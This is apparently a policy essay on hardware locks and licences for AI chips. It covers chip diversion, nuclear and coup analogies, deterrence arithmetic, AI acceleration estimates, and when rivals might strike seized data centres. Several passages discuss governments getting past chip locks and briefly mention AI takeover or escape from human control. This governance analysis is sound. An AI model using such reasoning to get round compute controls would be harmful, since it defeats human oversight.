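A gap between the number of chips a company imports and the number found at its sites is hard to interpret. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The difference doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the uncounted processors went to China. On 8 December 2026, American prosecutors charged a Chinese executive with helping Megaspeed send chips to China, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026).

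Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, which they call *material unaccounted for*. In 2003 Japan admitted it could not account for 206 kg of plutonium at its Tokai reprocessing plant, enough for about 25 bombs. Officials later attributed most of it to waste and poor estimates. Chips are easier to account for because they are whole objects with serial numbers. Keyholders could refuse to write off a broken chip until someone handed it over, though this would not work after a large fire or an air raid.

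They could also stop renewing the licence of any missing chip, so a government could keep using it only by getting past the lock. That limits the harm from a large loss. Small losses may be more dangerous than they look, because a few hundred chips are plenty for engineers to practise getting past the lock, and no satellite would find them. A 99% accurate registry would be good enough to estimate a country's compute, but at a site with 100,000 chips it could miss 1,000, more than enough for a laboratory.

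### How long earlier secrets lasted

Iran's two main enrichment plants stayed out of public view for years. An exiled opposition group exposed Natanz in August 2002, and the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the existence of Fordow in September 2009. Iran told the IAEA that it had started building Fordow in the second half of 2007, but satellite images showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006.

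The table compares these plants with three American smuggling cases. The dates of the shipments are prosecutors' allegations.

| What was hidden | When it began | When it became public | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant | Construction from about 2000 or 2001 | August 2002 | 1 to 2 years |
| Fordow enrichment plant | Construction from 2006 or 2007, with earlier work from 2002 | September 2009 | 2 to 3 years, or 7 from the earliest work |
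| About 1,600 H100s, ALX Solutions case | Exports from October 2022 | Charges in August 2025 | Up to 34 months |
| 400 older A100 chips, Janford Realtor case | Exports from October 2024 to January 2025 | Charges in November 2025 | 10 to 13 months |
| $510 million of servers, Supermicro case | Shipments in April and May 2025 | Charges in March 2026 | About 10 months |

These dates overstate how long detection took. American officials said in 2009 that they had been watching Fordow for years. In the Supermicro case, Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the charges became public. According to Scribner, the attorney general said in December 2026 that investigators had been working on the case for over a year.

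But the table includes only secrets that came out. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have detected about a quarter of the chips diverted to China, with a low estimate of 10% and a high estimate of 60% or 80% (the report gives both). This is an informed guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Some cases emerge only when researchers go back through old records. In September 2026, the research group C4ADS (2026) used trade data to identify 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025.

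The smuggled chips were ordinary ones that nobody monitored continuously, so the diversion of governed chips should be noticed sooner. But if foreign keyholders needed ten months to discover that chips had gone to a secret site, a lock that held for two or three months would have failed long before they found out.

Both Iranian plants became public before they had enriched any uranium, because Iran had to dig and build first. The centrifuge research behind them was smaller and stayed hidden much longer. Iran admitted in 2003 that it had begun this research in 1985, 17 years before Natanz was exposed. A covert bypass at an existing data centre would resemble the centrifuge research more than the plants, since the buildings, power and chips would already be in place.

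### Alarms that nobody acts on

Early in 1973, Israel put its forces on a costly alert to prepare for an Egyptian attack, but none came. That autumn, its military intelligence chiefs played down similar signs until hours before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The head of military intelligence had correctly thought war unlikely in the spring, which probably made him more confident in October.

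Keyholders would also have good reason to doubt an alarm. Suppose a government attempts a covert bypass in one month out of 1,000, and an alarm goes off in 90% of those months but also in 5% of ordinary ones. After one alarm, the chance that a bypass is being attempted is still less than 2%. A second independent alarm with the same error rates raises it to 24%, and a third to 85%. It would be reasonable for ministers to wait for the third alarm before imposing sanctions, but waiting would use up part of the delay the lock provides.

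Keyholders could take less drastic steps in the meantime. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause in computing, and partial penalties. Keyholders could also sign the next licence for a week instead of three months until inspectors had visited. If the alarm was false, this would only inconvenience the host. The short licence would not stop a government whose engineers had already broken the lock, but it would leave one still working on it with much less licensed time.

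## What weeks are worth in AI: Anthropic's training delay of 2026

How much a lock or a short licence hurts a government depends on what it could have done with the time it loses. One real example of lost time comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Pretraining* is the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. No incident had prompted the delay.

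Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a far smaller figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The group's model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

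### How six weeks became three days

The two figures can both be right, because Amodei was talking about when one model starts training and Lifland about when AI becomes dangerous.

In the AI Futures Project's model, AI reaches each milestone at some level of *effective compute*, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for how efficient the methods are. One milestone is the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to locate it by estimating how many times faster AI makes programmers now, finding how fast the excess of that number over 1 doubles, and extending the trend. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, one doubling takes them to 2 times and another to 3. The model also includes a feedback loop in which AI takes over more of the research,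 including choosing which experiments to run, so methods improve faster and produce better AI.

Anthropic's delay hardly affects this loop. Its researchers keep testing ideas with the models they already have, and whatever they learn by January can go into the postponed run. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this build-up of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang". The company loses the extra help the new model would have given its researchers for six weeks. If the new model would have made research 7% faster (an invented figure), going without it for 42 days would lose the company just under three days of progress. Lifland thinks the published estimate is slightly too low.

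The actual delay may have been even shorter than six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

A delay that applies to every new model has much larger effects. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would not use a new frontier model for research on better AI for 14 days after training it, and proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The table gives the AI Futures Project's estimates for both delays and for the cap on research compute that *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed.

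| What the company does | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Delays one pretraining run by six weeks and continues its research | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Waits 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waits 60 to 90 days each time | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
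| Uses at most 15% of its compute to improve capabilities, from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself |

With a 14-day wait, AI research always relies on models at least two weeks old. That matters little while progress is slow, but once AI improves quickly, a two-week-old model is well behind the newest one. This is probably why the later milestone is delayed by more than the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They think Amodei's proposals fall well short of the extra year or two he had hoped slower development might provide. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate.

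If a lock blocked only the largest training runs, a government that seized the chips would be in roughly Anthropic's position. It could keep experimenting on them and might lose only days.

### Training, running and ruling

A lock could delay training a stronger model, running an existing model at scale, or turning either into political or military power. Anthropic delayed only training. Customers and its own researchers kept using its existing models, so the estimate of two to three days is a poor guide to how far a six-week lock would set a government back.

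A government whose chips were all idle could not train models, run experiments or put AI agents to work on research, though people could still think of new ideas. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that even in a complete pause on frontier training, human researchers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. But a six-week lock on all its chips should set the government's training back by close to six weeks. If 15% of its compute were outside the lock, the estimate in the table suggests that its research would continue, but much more slowly.

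Running a finished model can produce results much sooner than training a new one. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as 440 people work in a year. A quarterly licence might leave someone who seized the compute 80 days of free use, almost 22 times as long as the agents took.

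In some ways, the comparison overstates what someone who seized the compute could do. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the agents had a long head start. A computer can also check proofs, so it can pick out one agent's success among thousands of failures. Nobody can check a plan for winning over an army this way. Breaking into computer systems is more like mathematics, because it is clear whether an attack has worked. A government with a few days of unrestricted use might therefore do best to have its agents look for flaws in the lock.

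Turning AI into power takes people as well as chips. Staff have to connect the models to police databases or military command systems, and officers have to act on the results. If this work takes 300 days and can continue while the chips are idle, a six-week lock may not slow it at all. If the staff need running models to test every step, the lock could delay them by the full six weeks. A government that had put AI into its ministries and army before the seizure would have done this work lawfully, perhaps years earlier.

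### Anthropic at twice its old pace

The best evidence on how fast AI is improving comes from the evaluation group METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers studied internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

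Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so progress on them may not carry over to the judgement that a seizure of power requires.

The assessment shocked Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They calculate that AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and all of them expect AI to replace even the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. Because their model had just missed so badly, its conversion of six weeks into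 three days deserves only moderate trust.

Small changes to such models also move the predicted dates a long way. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI only slowly gets better at telling whether a research result will be valuable in the real world. The model predicts that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything by February 2029, or by June 2027 if this skill improves as quickly as the AI Futures Project assumes. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, see good evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but are less sure how much it will speed up progress in AI's capabilities.

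### What a month is worth

If AI speeds up its own development, a month of development becomes more valuable to everyone who has chips. Even a delay like Anthropic's would then lose more progress. A new model that made research 30% faster instead of 7% would be worth almost ten days over the same six weeks. During a 60-day lock, rivals with working data centres could make what used to be 120 days of progress, if they too were moving at twice the old pace. In MacAskill's proposed project, where half the compute is outside the United States, the other founders might benefit in this way. People who opposed the seizure but had no advanced AI would get 60 days without any speedup.

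MacAskill thinks the ability to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable. The AI Futures Project argues that the timing would matter because, late in an intelligence explosion, the dangers are greater and more capable AI is available to help with safety and government. Developers who pause voluntarily can choose when to do so, but keyholders have to rely on the lock whenever someone seizes the compute. Developers can also keep using their chips for safety research while they pause training. Larsen and Dean expect that even a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to set up something more lasting.

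Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would expect a few weeks of compute to matter less. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. On this view, a government that got past a lock would still face months of slow work, during which its opponents could respond.

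This argument works well for whole economies, where millions of people have to change how they work. It is weaker for a ruler with a loyal security service, who can order a few thousand people to adopt a system and doesn't need the rest of the country to find it useful. The chance that a few weeks would matter therefore depends on how much of the organisational work a government has done before it seizes the chips.

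A small calculation shows how these views fit together. Suppose the lock holds for L days. The government's AI then has to do work that would have taken W days at the 2025 pace, and AI now gets through that work s times as fast. People need another O days to turn the result into power. The attempt succeeds after

L + W/s + O days

unless someone stops it first. In the table, W is 120, the lock holds for 60 days, and other states or people at home need 100 days from the seizure to stop the attempt. All of these numbers are invented.

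| Pace of AI (s) | Days of organisational work (O) | Days to success without a lock | Days to success with the lock | Is a 100-day response in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 120 | 180 | Yes, with or without the lock |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 120 | Only with the lock |
| 4 | 0 | 30 | 90 | No, even with the lock |
| 4 | 200 | 230 | 290 | Yes, with or without the lock |

The 60-day lock changes the outcome only if the government would need between 40 and 100 days after getting the chips to work. At the 2025 pace, it would need more than 100 days, so its opponents would not need the lock. When AI is twice as fast, the lock changes the outcome. When AI is four times as fast, the government loses more progress per locked day, but the lock would have to last more than 70 days to change the outcome.

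If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, most attempts would look like the last row of the table. Faster AI would then make little difference, because ministries and armies would still take 200 days to change. But if a government had already changed its ministries and armies, faster AI would leave its opponents less time once the lock failed. Keyholders facing such a government would eventually need a lock that held for nearly all of the 100 days they would take to respond.

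## Whether the expected delay deters a government from trying

A lock that would eventually fail can still protect the chips if it deters a government from attacking it. *Deterrence by denial* makes an attempt look unlikely to work, while *deterrence by punishment* threatens harm in response, even if the attempt works. According to *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study for the US Army, some classic theorists thought denial was more persuasive. An attacker can count the troops on a border, but has to guess whether anyone will carry out a threat to punish.

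Delay contributes to both. It gives people at home and abroad time to stop the attempt, and the government has to get through weeks of sanctions and unrest without the AI it wanted. Leaders are also often punished only if they fail. A Seoul court could sentence Yoon to life in prison because his attempt collapsed, while Fujimori governed for eight more years after his succeeded.

### When an attempt pays

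Let V be what a leader gains if the attempt succeeds and L what the leader loses if it fails, both measured against not trying. If q is the chance that someone stops the attempt, the leader can expect to gain (1 − q)V − qL. This is above zero only when

q < V/(V + L)

In the earlier example, the lock holds for about 60 days and the keyholders need about 50 days to respond. With the uncertainties assumed there, the keyholders stop the state 69% of the time if they learn of the attempt on day 1, and 29% of the time if they learn of it on day 20.

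| Value of success compared with the cost of failure | Chance of being stopped at which trying no longer pays | Detection on day 1 (69%) | Detection on day 20 (29%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 25% | Deters | Deters |
| Equal | 50% | Deters | Does not deter |
| Three times | 75% | Does not deter | Does not deter |

About half of the coup attempts that Powell and Thyne counted succeeded. If the plotters judged their odds about right, they must have wanted success at least about as much as they feared failure. This inference doesn't extend to people who saw the same odds and decided not to attempt a coup.

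A fairly small chance of being caught can be enough to deter cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar arithmetic to two countries that agree to pause AI development. In its main example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret advance that goes unanswered is worth 3.2, and the race that follows if the other side catches the advance in time is worth 1.0. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 (V) if it succeeds and loses it 1.5 (L) if it is caught in time, so a 32% chance of being caught in time makes cheating no better than complying. Monitoring that takes an average of 31 months to find a secret programme could provide that chance if the other side had a year to respond.

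At that level of monitoring, though, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. Gan's numbers are illustrative, and a real government might value success more than the other side had assumed, in which case it would try and probably succeed.

The deterrent also weakens with time. Computing power keeps growing during Gan's pause, so a country that starts cheating later catches up sooner. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause and less than six after two years. In the main example, after about 19 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to almost 32 months. A compute lock could become less effective in the same way, because 60 days of delay would protect less if a government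 could do more with the chips on day 61.

### Two blocs and an agreement

Aarne and Petrie model an agreement between two rival states or blocs that use flexHEG chips. Each side can keep the agreement or secretly break it. If one side breaks it and the other finds out, both develop AI as fast as they can.

Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each side, and winning the race is worth w. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe such as a great-power war or AI that escapes human control. If d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and p is the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't, breaking the agreement is worth w(1 − d)p. The agreement therefore holds if

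w(1 − d)p < 1

Aarne and Petrie consider w = 1.5 and d = 10% reasonable. The agreement then holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. The table gives this threshold for other values of w and d.

| Value of winning (w) | 5% chance of catastrophe | 10% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
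| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

If d, the chance of catastrophe, is greater than 1 − 1/w, no head start makes defection worthwhile. With w at 1.5, this holds for any chance of catastrophe above one third. Aarne and Petrie print the condition as d > 1/w, which is an algebra slip.

The 10% figure is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The value of 1.5 for w has less support. Aarne and Petrie calculate that w would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. They chose 1.5 by assuming that states care much more about keeping what they have than about gaining more.

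Between equal rivals, even a defector with no head start wins half the time, so if the threshold is below 0.5, as it is everywhere in the bottom row, the agreement fails however quickly the other side notices. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the threshold falls below 0.5 once winning is worth more than about 2.2. The model gives reason for optimism about an agreement between two powers that are fairly content with their position, but much less if one of them expects to lose its place.

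Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several simplifications in the model. For example, most states would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI, and accounting for this would make defection more tempting. For shared control, the largest omission is domestic politics. The model treats each state as a single player, but a president who seizes a data centre would be weighing a personal future. Suppose a president who keeps the rules has to leave office, and values that outcome a fifth as much as holding power permanently. Then w is 5, and the threshold is 0.22 if the chance of catastrophe is 10%.

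There would also be no threat of the same response. A rival bloc that catches a cheat can start racing to develop AI, but a parliament or a supreme court can't, because it has no chips of its own.

### The cheat's head start

Locks on chips can make an agreement between states less stable. Under an agreement based only on verification, chips report their activity but don't block any of it. If one side cheats and the other notices, the other can stop complying the same day. Under enforced rules, everyone's chips block forbidden work. A state that has secretly prepared a bypass can unlock its own chips, while its rivals' chips stay locked until they find a bypass too. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable, provided it dealt with the dangers that led to the agreement.

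Suppose a state frees its chips on day 0 and its rivals find out on day 20. Under an agreement with verification alone, it has a 20-day lead. If the rivals also need 60 days to get past locks on their own chips, the lead is 80 days. Suppose the shorter lead gave the cheating state a 60% chance of winning and the longer one 85%. The agreement with verification alone would hold, because 60% is below the 0.74 threshold, but the one with locks would fail. If the locks took the rivals 120 days to beat, the lead would grow to 140 days, because the cheating state would already have beaten its own in secret.

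A veto makes this worse. If every approver must sign a change to the rules, a government that cheats can refuse to sign and keep everyone else bound by the existing rules. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states. A rule that lets the others act without the cheating government, like MacAskill's six-of-nine rule for model weights, would remove most of that government's extra lead, but major states would probably still insist on a veto.

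The size of the head start also depends on how the bypass works. If engineers have to tamper with each chip by hand, the cheating government frees its chips slowly, and its rivals may catch it when only a few are running. A software flaw could free a very large number of chips at once.

Under a verification agreement, everyone would still own large numbers of unrestricted chips, so its collapse could start a sudden and very dangerous race. Chips used only for verification would also do nothing to delay a government that seized them. They do have a political advantage, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), because they give states no coercive power they did not already have.

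Aarne and Petrie prefer verification except when breaking the rules even briefly could be decisive. Even an immediate response would then come too late, and enforced rules would be more stable. With almost continuous verification, a violation would have to become decisive within perhaps a few hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025. OpenAI's 88-hour solution to the Navier–Stokes problem makes it easier to imagine now, but proving a theorem doesn't require getting past an enemy's defences. States that seriously expected such an attack would have good reason to accept locks despite the head start.

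### Does making it harder put people off?

The best experiments on denial come from research on crime. Stein and Levi's *Testing Deterrence by Denial* (2023) reviewed them to see whether denial might deter terrorists. It found support for stronger physical barriers and human guards, while public surveillance was less effective. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* adds that harsher punishment does little to deter crime. In the break-even formula, this favours measures that make failure more likely over threats that make failure worse. But these findings may not apply to a president, who has only one government to take over and can't look for an easier target as a burglar usually can.

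Coups are a closer comparison, but the evidence from them is less encouraging. Many rulers create separate security forces to balance the army, so that soldiers who attempt a coup must expect armed resistance. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) combines data from many countries with 16 case studies and finds that these forces make coups less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. But De Bruin says in an interview that the practice "doesn't actually deter coup attempts" and sometimes provokes them (Hamilton College, *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*).

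Those figures may hide some deterrent effect, because rulers who expect a coup have the most reason to create such forces. Also, most of the plotters De Bruin studied were soldiers trying to remove a ruler, whereas the main worry with compute is seizure by the ruler. Still, keyholders would be unwise to assume that a lock that makes seizures fail will also deter governments from attempting them.

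### Leaders who misjudge

Everything above depends on what the leader believes about the odds. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a test in which nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. When they said 90%, the statements were true only 57% of the time.

Suppose failure would hurt a leader twice as much as success would help. Trying then makes sense only if the chance of success is above 67%. If an adviser says the engineers are 90% sure to get past the lock before anyone reacts, the leader goes ahead. But if that 90% is as unreliable as the officials' was, the real chance is 57%, which is too low to justify trying. The leader would then make the attempt even though the other keyholders had correctly calculated that it wasn't worth the risk.

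The officials were answering a survey quickly, and careful analysis can do better. The same article cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were not confident enough. But a leader planning an illegal seizure can't ask the whole intelligence service to check the plan. The people who know about it will mostly be loyalists, who may not want to bring bad news.

Misjudgement can also help the keyholders. A lock that would hold for a month deters as well as one that would hold for a year, as long as the leader believes it would hold for a year. Alexander George and Richard Smoke, whose work Mazarr and colleagues draw on, found that in almost every case they studied, the attacker first wanted to be satisfied that the risks were calculable and controllable. It is hard to satisfy a leader of this when nobody has beaten the lock, because engineers can't honestly promise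 a date by which they will. The advantage disappears if engineers have already beaten it in secret.

### Leaders with little to lose

Mazarr and colleagues coded 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to deter an attack on another country or territory. They counted 24 successes and 11 failures, and left four continuing cases undecided. Deterrence worked in 10 of the 19 decided cases in which the aggressor was highly motivated, and in 14 of the other 16. Some of the coding is debatable. For example, they count a 1989 show of force in Panama as a success, although it ended when the United States invaded.

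They also found that desperation seems to cause more aggression than opportunism does. A desperate leader is harder to deter because not trying is no longer safe. Say a leader values success at 10, failure at −10 and quiet retirement at 0. A 50% chance of being stopped is then enough to deter. If the alternative to trying is a prison sentence that the leader values at −8, success would leave the leader 18 better off and failure only 2 worse off, so deterrence requires a 90% chance of being stopped. No published estimate for a chip lock comes close to supporting a figure that high.

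Heavier sentences for failed coups therefore make an attempt riskier for a leader who has done nothing illegal yet, but a leader who already faces such a sentence has less reason to stop. Mazarr and colleagues recommend being "firm but flexible", which means leaving an adversary some acceptable way out. For a president this might be a safe retirement, though voters and courts could reasonably object to rewarding the threat of a coup.

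In some cases even certain failure would not deter a government. According to Mazarr and colleagues, Egypt did not expect or need to win when it attacked Israel in 1973, because it valued the attack itself. A government might likewise seize a data centre to show that foreigners could not tell it what to do, and it would then hardly care if the chips sat idle for sixty days.

### Threats that nobody believes

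During the Cold War, the United States kept about 7,000 troops in West Berlin. They could not have held the city, but the strategist Thomas Schelling argued that their deaths would force Washington to fight. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) disputes this. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Soviet archives have also since shown that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev intended to invade West Berlin, so the troops there had no planned attack to deter.

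The article contrasts Korea in 1949, when a substantial American force deterred the North from invading, with Korea in 1950, when a small one did not. An attacker facing a token, or tripwire, force can hope to win before help arrives and then dig in, so that fighting back no longer seems worthwhile. A larger force makes a quick win less likely. Mazarr and colleagues consider tripwires more effective in later Korean cases, but the United States then had about 40,000 or more troops on the peninsula.

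An alarm on an unlocked chip tells the keyholders that a government has broken the rules, but the government may already have what it wanted before they agree on a response. A lock slows the attempt even if no one abroad dares to respond.

Even perfect monitoring can fail to deter a government that doubts the others would respond to cheating. In another version of Gan's example, a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leading country would then do better to stay paused than to respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to race isn't credible for the first six months, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. In Aarne and Petrie's model, more danger always makes the agreement safer, because they count losing as no better than catastrophe, so the wronged side has nothing to lose by racing. Gan's version seems closer to how a frightened cabinet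 would reason. A threat to refuse to renew a licence is more credible, since carrying it out doesn't require anyone to start a dangerous race.

Rivals could also threaten sabotage, and *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this threat already deters. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such deterrence would require clear limits that others can monitor, the ability and will to act, and a target that weighs the costs as expected. It also warns that governments may be too slow to develop the methods. Mazarr and colleagues found no failures of deterrence in cases where the United States had made clear what it wanted and what the consequences would be, so keyholders have a reason to announce their response in advance.

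*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that if AI projects became hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A government might not believe that anyone would bomb a data centre in its territory over a disputed licence. But if the chips were going to be idle for two months anyway, rivals could start with sanctions and cyberattacks, which are more credible threats.

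## When a delay invites an attack or an early seizure

If a government seizes a data centre and expects to need 60 days to break the lock keeping the chips idle, rivals have time to try sanctions first. But a rival willing to bomb the building also has a reason to do it before the 60 days are up. The lock may also encourage an earlier seizure, because a government that expects the other keyholders to refuse its next operating licence would do better to take the chips while they are still running.

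### Why a state might fight now rather than later

A *preventive attack* is one that a state makes on a rival that is growing stronger, because it would rather fight now than later. Such attacks are puzzling, because war destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) explains them by a *commitment problem*. Both sides would prefer some deal to fighting, but the side that will be stronger later can't bind itself to keep it.

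Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100, and a war would do damage worth 10 to each. A is falling behind, but it has a 60% chance of winning a war today, so it can expect 50 from fighting and B can expect 30. Both would do better by splitting the prize 60–40 in A's favour. But in two months B will have its AI running, and A's chance of winning will drop to 20%. B could then expect 70 from a war, so it would concede at most 30. B can promise today to go on conceding 60, but it will gain by breaking the promise. A can therefore expect 50 if it fights now and at most 30 if it waits, so it attacks.

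In this example, an attack is worthwhile if the fall in the chance of winning, multiplied by the prize, is greater than the two sides' combined war costs. The fall is worth 40 and the costs are 20. A lock that only delays the rival leaves the fall just as large. It also sets the fall at a date that both sides can estimate, and the weaker side can still act before then.

Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism behind preemptive attacks, in which a state strikes first because it expects to be attacked. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war in that period. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) says that a lead of several months might be enough to prompt strikes on AI infrastructure.

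A government that had seized a data centre could try to calm its rivals by promising restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might make such a promise believable, and finds it difficult. Making sacrifices to show restraint proves little, because a state that plans to dominate others gains even more from avoiding a preventive war than a peaceful state does, and would make the same sacrifices. Leaders who are sincere now may also change their minds once they have the power. Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or expect to catch up later, since partial reassurance may then be enough. But a government that had just broken a written agreement with its fellow keyholders would find it harder to reassure rivals than the United States would in the case they describe.

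### Osirak, June 1981

Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor shows how a deadline can affect when a state strikes. France had sold the reactor to Iraq, and by the spring of 1981 it was almost ready for fuel at its site near Baghdad. Israeli leaders believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Any bomb was still years away, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government expected the reactor to start up in July or September. The government said afterwards that no Israeli government would have bombed a running reactor, because the attack could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor on 7 June.

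Israel's deadline was therefore the last date for a clean strike, which came long before the last date for stopping an Iraqi bomb. Begin also faced an election on 30 June, and doubted that his opponent, Shimon Peres, would order the attack if elected. Peres had written to him in May arguing against it. Either date would have put the raid in early summer, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

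The raid's effect on Iraq was mixed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who drew on new Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the attack. It had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, but the reactor was a poor way to get one because French technicians and international inspectors were likely to notice any misuse. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret programme to enrich uranium. This route was slower and harder, and the programme was very inefficient, but Braut-Hegghammer found that a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

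Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, as defenders of the raid point out, but nobody knows whether it would have had one by then with the reactor intact. The raid seems to have made the technical work harder while making Iraq much more determined to do it. It also led Iraq to hide the work. Inspectors had known about the reactor, but they learned the size of the enrichment programme only after the 1991 war. The bombing in Iran in 2025 left inspectors with a similar problem.

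A strike on a seized data centre would probably be most effective before its chips are unlocked. Until then, most of what an attacker would want to destroy is in one place. Once the chips run, the government can train a model and copy it to other sites, so bombing the original building achieves much less. A government that lost its governed chips in a raid might also turn to ordinary chips at hidden sites, as Iraq turned from a reactor under inspection to a secret enrichment programme.

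### Fear of the other side's fear

Sometimes neither side wants to attack, but each fears that the other might. Thomas Schelling illustrated this with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar simply leave, but each may shoot because the other may be about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether this mutual fear could make a small initial chance of attack grow, even between two rational players.

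A simple example, which is not Schelling's own model, shows how fear could multiply the chance of an attack. Suppose each side has a 5% chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and each percentage point of fear that the other will attack adds 0.8 points to the chance that it strikes first. The 5% becomes 9%, then 12.2%, and eventually settles at 25%. If each point of fear added only 0.4 points, the chance would settle at about 8%. The two sides are equally hostile in both cases, but in the first, each has more to gain by moving first or more to lose by moving second.

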